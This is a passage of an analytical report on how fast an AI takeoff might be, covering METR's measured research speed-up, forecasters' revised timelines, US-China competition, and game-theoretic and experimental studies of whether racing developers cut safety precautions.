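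This is good evidence against reading a test score as a measure of useful work, and METR has the same concern about its own index. It is weaker evidence against METR's main finding, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published data in the same detail. Three companies may also be moving at different speeds.

### The wider economy

A faster pace at Anthropic may not show up in the wider economy for years. Output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2.1% a year over the long run, a rate that doubles it in about 33 years. Slow adoption of AI could keep growth near that rate well into a takeoff.

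In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, though AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. If he is right, output per hour would still look ordinary when AI passed human researchers.

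### Forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project dated the full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published that spring. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. METR's report then led to a much larger change. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the revision:

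- Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.
- All the forecasters expected that milestone at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.
- They put the chance of a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.
- If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

Most of these are forecasts of when takeoff begins, but they can also be used to estimate its length. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 would be less than a year apart, which would probably be an intermediate takeoff.

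Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he doubted Anthropic's survey figures but said a real fourfold productivity gain would radically shorten his timelines. He has since said that METR's report shifted his view a lot toward superintelligence arriving within one to two years. Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

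These changes all rest largely on the judgment of one team, METR, whose best evidence the forecasters can't see, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. The AI Futures Project said METR's report was the largest single influence on its revision, and Greenblatt was reacting to the same report. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but wrote in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating", and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

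Christiano's change of view is the most striking because he was the leading advocate of a slow takeoff. In three public lectures in November 2026, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

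He argued partly from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also gets far more attention and money. The difference in compute is important because checking a proof requires no experiments. The surge in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how fast a field can move when it has to wait for experiments.

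His new forecast would be hard to reconcile with his old test. Suppose AI far better than people arrived in late 2027 and world output then doubled during 2028. By his test, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had also doubled between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If output grew about 3% a year through 2026, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions has held up better than the test. Imperfect AI researchers did come first, and companies did use them. But he now seems to expect very little time between the imperfect version and the next one.

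### One doubling and three futures

By this report's definition, the takeoff hasn't started. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR measured the pace before a takeoff. For several possible paces from here, the table shows how long it would take, starting in October 2026, to make the progress that would have taken ten years at the earlier rate.

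| What the pace does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Falls back to the earlier rate | 10 years |
| Stays at twice the earlier rate | 5 years |
| Doubles again after every two years' worth of progress | Under 12 months |

Rodriguez describes the last possibility, in which two years of progress take six months, the next two years' worth takes three months, and the next takes six weeks. The final two years' worth in the table would take about eleven days, which is the speed of a hard takeoff, but with plenty of warning. A rate that doubled and stayed doubled would be far too slow for a hard takeoff, since a few hundred hours would contain less than a month of ordinary progress. But the transition would probably not take decades either, unless superintelligence is much further away than most of these forecasters think.

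The scores are not yet enough to distinguish between these futures. The trend line became about twice as steep around October 2025, which could be a one-time increase to a new steady rate. If the feedback loop were strengthening, the line would keep getting steeper, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further. But one year of data from a handful of models is too little to show whether that will continue.

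A better test will come as AI takes over more of the research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If the pace is still about double by then, diminishing returns or scarce compute must be offsetting most of the gains from the extra labor. If it has doubled again, the limit on the pace will depend more on how short Anthropic can make a training run.

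## Whether nations hurry the change and companies slow it

The clearest acceleration anyone has measured in AI research happened inside a company. This counts against turning Vinge's nightmare into a general rule that rival governments produce hard takeoffs and firms selling products produce soft ones. Vinge said only that the speed might depend on whether there was a military arms race. But the rule has some intuitive appeal, and if it were right, keeping governments out of AI development would be a good way to slow it down.

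### Four combinations

If the rule held, slow takeoffs led by governments and fast ones led by companies should be hard to find, or even to imagine.

Vinge's two "manhattan projects" are the original case of governments driving a hard takeoff. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, though companies do most of the research in it. An American company automates its own research, the Chinese government pools its country's AI researchers and steals the company's model, and each government presses on because it fears the other. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that such a theft was "quite plausible". Security staff at the leading companies had told him that the companies were probably already penetrated. In the scenario, about four months pass between AI that matches the best human researchers and superintelligence. Even with the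 race speeding it up, this takeoff is intermediate and lasts about ten times as long as Vinge's.

A slow change led by governments is easier to picture. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that machines may eventually fight too fast for people to follow, but this will take decades. Armies don't really know what works until they fight a war, and established branches often resist new weapons, as the cavalry did with tanks.

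Companies could also produce a hard takeoff without government help. Neither Yudkowsky's jump inside one project nor the marketing coup on Vinge's 2005 list requires a state. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the outcomes he would bet on and put first a "very hard takeoff" from networks of many small processors. He mentioned no arms race in connection with it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case for a soft takeoff led by companies, in which ordinary firms take decades to reorganize around AI.

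| Driver | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Vinge's two rival projects | Scharre's militaries, which adopt AI over decades |
| Companies | Yudkowsky's jump inside one project | Narayanan and Kapoor's firms, which reorganize over decades |

The soft cases rest on experience with earlier technologies, while the hard ones are stories and models, because nobody has been through a hard takeoff. The soft cases also describe how people adopt AI, and a laboratory could finish its takeoff before adoption got very far. So the table shows that all four combinations are conceivable, but not how likely each is. That depends on how governments and companies affect the pace.

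### What a national crash program could add

One argument that governments speed up the change is that they can spend more than companies. In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. They thought a program of that size would be beyond the means of private firms and might shorten a path of ten years or more to between three and a half and eight years.

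Money helps only if people know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas explain this using a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on it at once. In 1932, the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives around it. By 1942 physicists had a roadmap. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage in AI the "runway", and warn that governments could lose interest in cooperation rather suddenly once they believe they have reached it.

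Governments can also get the timing wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. According to Levin and Maas, the agency had only a primitive idea of what this would involve.

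The idea of a crash program returned in November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But the financial case for one has weakened. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 financial year, so a government that spent what Levin and Maas had in mind would now only match one company.

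A government can still do things that a company can't, such as ordering rival firms to pool their chips and researchers, removing obstacles to building power plants, and classifying the results. But keeping the work secret would slow it. Rodriguez writes that AI companies don't try very hard to stop Chinese spies because measures that might work would slow them down relative to their competitors. A secret national project would have to take those measures anyway.

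Other large government projects took much longer than the bomb did:

| Project | Duration | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3.5 years | 0.4% of GDP at its peak |
| Apollo program | 8 years | 0.4% of GDP at its peak |
| Large Hadron Collider | About 10 years | $475 million |
| ITER fusion reactor | 12 years (projected) | Just under $2 billion |
| Human Genome Project | 13 years | $400 million |
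| LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector | 19 years | Under $33 million |

Levin and Maas attribute the difference to urgency. Leaders wanted the bomb and the moon landing because they feared a rival, but no such fear drove gravitational-wave research. This supports the view that rivalry, rather than state ownership alone, speeds up state projects. But even the Manhattan Project lasted about 30,000 hours. It is a precedent for bringing an invention forward by years, which for AI would make the takeoff start earlier, but it provides very little evidence about how long the takeoff would last.

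### Sabotage and export controls

Rivalry can also slow AI down, because each side has reasons to obstruct the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centers if those failed. The threat of sabotage is supposed to keep both sides from trying.

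In his review *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz found it reasonable to expect that countries facing a rival's superintelligence would consider preventive action, up to war. He also described an opposing pressure, in which a country in a tight contest may feel it has to deploy superintelligence itself or lose.

Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A spy agency has time to notice a year-long takeoff, convince its government and disable a data center, but it might not finish its first report on one that lasts two weeks. Sabotage therefore works best against takeoffs that are already fairly slow. A state that thinks it can finish in weeks has a reason to hide its project and hurry.

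Export controls are a milder way to hinder a rival. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and it has recently tightened its rules for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips made by Huawei. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this advantage will become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers.

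Export controls slow the country that is behind but do not speed up the leader. If governments compete mostly in this way, their rivalry widens the gap between the two countries without making the most advanced AI arrive sooner.

### How far customers hold companies back

Companies have several reasons to move gradually. They earn money from each improvement, and their investors want to see sales along the way, so they sell each one instead of waiting years for a perfect product. Customers want reliable tools and complain when a new version breaks something. A firm whose product causes harm can end up in court, which worries a secret weapons laboratory much less.

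AI companies release their models in steps. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable led the public closed models at different points between June and December 2026. They scored at least 323 in June, at least 337 by the start of September, and 368 by December on an index that combines many tests. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one company was holding back an exciting breakthrough, its own products or a competitor's would probably include it within about six months.

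But customers, courts and most investors respond to what a company sells. A company whose AI can do AI research will want to use it first on its own research, where it has no customers to satisfy. METR's estimate for Anthropic included unreleased models. Kokotajlo thought a six-month delay before the public heard of a breakthrough was tolerable at the pace of 2025, but unacceptable once a company had fully automated its research. If research moved ten times as fast as usual, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress.

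Companies also race each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

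Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But the heads of the companies would have little reason to call for a slowdown together if customers and investors were already holding the companies back. Amodei's proposal depends on coordination, which suggests that he doesn't expect the market to slow the companies down.

Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the United States must keep its lead over China. In September 2026, then, the American government wanted speed and the leading companies said they wanted less of it, which fits the rule that nations hurry the change and companies slow it. Their actions fit the rule less well, because the companies were the ones improving AI so quickly, and the government contributed mainly by refusing to slow them.

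### Are the United States and China racing to superhuman AI?

American leaders talk as if they were in a race. Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to govern AI. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high".

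So far the task force has little in common with Vinge's national project, despite its name. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump hadn't said what powers the task force would have. Its first job is to write a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. "Super intelligence" also has a different meaning here than in the rest of this report. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", so leading the world in "super intelligence" could simply mean having the best chatbots.

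There is less evidence about what China wants. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers, which shows rivalry but not a Chinese plan to build superhuman AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. She checks several supposed Chinese advantages:

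- **Talent:** of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power can't make up for missing chips.
- **Data:** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American companies start training on much the same material.

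Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for a different reason. He notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks the two countries are in an "adoption competition" over whose armed forces learn to use AI well, and argues that in most military revolutions, having the technology first mattered less than working out how to use it.

This is a good argument about armies, but it doesn't settle who is racing to build superhuman AI. Private companies pay for most of that work, so it wouldn't show up in the Pentagon's budget. Scharre was also speaking in October 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic had become clear. He does see a danger of an arms race in the speed of fighting, where each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster.

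How closely the two countries compete is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the increase doesn't mean that anyone sped up or slowed down. The closed-model companies may also have had private models at that level much earlier.

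Other estimates put China further behind:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, if current restrictions bite | Up to 9 months |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts the gap at six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. They copy methods that Americans have shown to work, and they train their own models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. The article compares this to "drafting" in a bicycle race, where a rider saves energy by following a leader who blocks the wind. If that is right, American progress partly speeds up Chinese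 companies, so going faster would widen the American lead less than it seems. China's speed would also be poor evidence of a state-led sprint.

One side's belief that it is in a race may be enough to start one. The American bomb project began partly out of fear of a German one that never came close to succeeding. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Without answers to these questions, no measured lead would be large enough to end the race.

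The United States and China are competing over chips, products and military uses of AI, and American leaders treat this as a race. There is much weaker evidence of the race Vinge imagined, between two national projects each trying to build superhuman AI first. That could change quickly if either government decided the other was close to succeeding. Kokotajlo expects governments to eventually see a rival's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much like a hostile neighbor's nuclear program.

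### How much the driver can change the speed

Suppose a takeoff inside one company would last a year, and a government then gives the company more chips and so more AI researchers. Some of the extra work would duplicate what others are doing. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for this effect is λ = 0.6, which means that multiplying these inputs by n multiplies the speed of progress by n^0.6.

| Increase in AI researchers and chips | Speed-up | Length of the takeoff |
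|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months |
| 5 times | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 4 | 3 months |
| 100 times | 16 | 23 days |
| 280 times | 29 | 300 hours |

The table's second row shows what a government would get by merging five equal companies. The merger would matter a great deal, but the takeoff would still be intermediate. To reach Vinge's few hundred hours, the government would need about 280 times the original inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI companies were roughly tripling their training compute each year without any wartime effort, and at that rate a 280-fold increase takes about five years. The table also overstates how much the government could speed up the takeoff, because it ignores the minimum time that a training run needs.

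Technical facts can make a much bigger difference. In the earlier example of ten doublings, raising the returns parameter, r, from 1.2 to 2 shortens the last five doublings from a year to eleven days. This speeds up progress more than the 280-fold increase in inputs would, and neither governments nor companies can choose r.

Governments could still cause a sudden jump if they had previously restrained AI research. Suppose a country limited how many of its chips companies could use for AI research, then lifted the limit in a panic because a rival seemed close. The unused chips would be an overhang, and research could speed up overnight by up to the maximum shown in the table. This is probably the most plausible way for a race between states to make a takeoff more sudden.

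Governments and companies can lengthen a takeoff more easily than they can shorten it. A court order, a sabotaged power station or a shortage of chips can add months, while extra money saves less time because some of it funds duplicated work and some training runs can't get any shorter. A race between two nations would probably start the takeoff sooner and could shorten it from a year to a few months. It could produce a takeoff of a few hundred hours only if the technology already allowed something close to that, and in that case a company might manage it without a race.

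## Whether a race makes developers skip safety checks

Even if a race shortens a takeoff by only a few months, it could change how developers spend the months that remain. The common worry is that competition makes each developer take less care than it would without rivals, even though all of them would prefer that none did. That shared preference would mean they are stuck in a situation that none of them wanted and none can leave on its own, rather than content to accept more risk for more speed.

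Two AI lab leaders have said they would prefer a slower race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Their preference doesn't show that any developer has skipped a safety test, and the argument that developers will do so comes mostly from game theory.

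### A game with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- **Skill:** chance gives each team a skill *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety:** each team chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Winning:** a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
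- **Outcome:** the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity:** a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but teams' skills usually differ by more than that. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on which team takes the bigger risk.

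Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

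s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is larger than en

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

### Two teams, worked through

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, there is no disaster if both take full precautions. Each then has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its AI has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected value rises to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut safety too. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where a further cut would no longer raise a team's expected value.

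By then each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it was at the start. The more skilled team still wins, because both have given up the same amount of safety. Both would rather have kept full precautions, but a team that kept them would have risked losing the race if the other cut its own.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams skip more safety precautions when they know more about their own and their rivals' skill. If each team knows only its own skill, a team of skill *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. If everyone's skill is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

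Suppose the two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.5. The better team wins in all three cases, but it takes different risks:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Average chance over all possible skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Their own skill | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Both skills | 0.3 | 70% | 67% |

In the last case, the weaker team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the skill gap of 0.3. If the leader chose 0.5, the weaker team could choose 0.19 and win. Its AI would then fail four times in five, but with *e* = 1 it prefers that to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the weaker team would need a safety level below zero to win.

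A team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to cut safety than a team that doesn't know how close its rival is. A small cut could decide a close race, but it would make no difference against most of the rivals a team might face. When the gap is 0.05, the leader keeps only 5% of full safety.

### More enmity and more teams

The same formulas give the average chance of disaster for other races with μ = 1:

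| Teams | Enmity | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity raises the danger in every case because it makes winning more valuable. More teams usually raise it too, since each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

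Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI companies or governments, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful, but they also depend on the assumptions that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, chooses only once, and always loses a point of speed for each point of safety.

Shulman and Armstrong argued, in an abstract for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, that enmity could be very high in a race to an intelligence explosion. A country a few months behind in nuclear weapons could still deter its rival, but a country a few months behind when the explosion began could end up many generations of technology behind, and the leader might then be able to disarm it safely. Shulman and Armstrong also relaxed the assumption that everyone knows the true risk. If governments disagree about the danger, those with the most optimistic estimates will cut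 the most corners and are the most likely to take the lead, even if nobody changes their mind about safety.

### When safety costs less speed

Suppose a point of safety slows a team by only half a point of speed. The race is then equivalent to one in which skills vary twice as widely, with μ = 2 instead of 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero if no skills are known, and from 67% to 42% if all skills are known. If safety didn't slow teams at all, none would have a reason to cut it. The danger of a race therefore depends a great deal on how much each precaution slows development, and precautions differ in this. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, while waiting six months to study a model before using it for research only causes delay.

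Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that cheaper compute can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed. In their model, each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. But if there are only a few firms, giving each of them more resources makes development both safer and faster.

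They also found that once the number of firms passes a threshold, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda said that firms do this "because other firms are racing." This fits the behavior of executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it, but executives who think the risk is worth taking might behave the same way.

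Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can push firms to release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but can also make them wait to learn from what happens to a rival's release.

### Whether rivals can respond to each other

The 2013 model implies that teams would be safer knowing less about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests the opposite. In its model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. When it is high, holding back is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can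 happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* similarly shows that if firms take too long to see that a rival has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, even though both would have stopped had they seen each other do so.

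The two approaches disagree because they make different assumptions about what competitors know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues model teams that know how skilled their rivals are and choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can see whether a rival has slowed down and respond. Which model is more realistic depends partly on the length of the takeoff. Over several years, companies could watch each other and respond to a rival's caution with their own. A takeoff of a few hundred hours would end before anyone could confirm that a rival had stopped, so each side's choice would be close to the single, irreversible one in the 2013 model.

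### Less time rather than fewer checks

A race can reduce safety even if developers skip no tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare the capability a developer can handle safely with the capability it has reached. Racing makes capability grow faster, leaves researchers less time to work with each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and draws people and AI systems away from safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

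Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the loss of time by modeling three companies that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each always spends 5% on safety, so none cuts its safety budget. But safety knowledge builds up over time, and a faster takeoff leaves less time for it to do so. A catastrophe ruins all three companies, but when they move at equal speeds, each adds only a third of the total danger, so each has too little reason to slow down.

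In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the companies race. Under a single rule that maximizes their joint profits, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then chose how strongly the companies want to arrive first so that racing would produce that pace. The result is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a real race is. The rule is also extreme, since companies would spend 0.06% of their compute on improving AI, which is close to stopping.

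Changing the number of companies is more informative:

| Racing companies | Compute spent on capability | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

All of these are intermediate takeoffs, so the race never comes close to producing a hard one in this model. Gan also simulated requiring each of three companies to devote 25% of its compute to safety. The chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies responded by raising the share they devoted to capability from 50% to 75%. At least in the model, safety requirements lose some of their effect when they don't limit the speed of development.

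The benefit of slowing down depends on safety knowledge accumulating in the meantime. When Gan assumed that it didn't, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the joint rule, because delay only meant more months with a dangerous system.

### A calculation in the middle of a war

The Manhattan Project is a famous case of a safety check during a race. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to Shulman and Armstrong, the physicists made informal calculations at the time, which suggested that this was extremely improbable. A formal report confirmed the result only in 1946, after the tests.

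The people racing to build the atomic bomb still asked whether it might destroy the world. This counts against the claim that racers ignore risks altogether. But their check was informal, which fits a milder claim that people under pressure settle for a quick check and leave the careful one until later.

The case is a weak test either way because a few physicists could do the calculation with almost no delay to the bomb, and the result was reassuring. Nobody had to choose between a large risk and a long delay. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the history provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

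It isn't clear how much the race still mattered by the end of the Manhattan Project. Germany, the rival the project's founders had feared, surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. The project continued while the war against Japan went on, which suggests that momentum and an unfinished war can drive a program even without a competitor.

### People playing at a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five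 chance of ending after each further round.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and attitudes to risk didn't predict choices. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

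An exploratory analysis of the data showed that players reacted to each other. In its fullest version, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. This resembles the 2013 model, in which each team gradually cuts safety because the other has.

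Every player in the experiment was in a race, so there was no comparison group without a rival, and the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people careless. The researchers also found the patterns in analyses they hadn't planned. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, but in an AI disaster everyone would suffer, which could make people more careful or make them feel that their own caution was pointless.

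### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies are better evidence than studies of volunteers, and one such policy changed in 2026 for the reason the theory predicts. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, but it removed the promise in February. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

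The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix ties some promises to other companies:

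- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to.
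- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise is close to the leader's rule in the 2013 model, where the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead. Neither of the first two promises requires a delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That case is the most dangerous one in the model, and it may also be the most likely.

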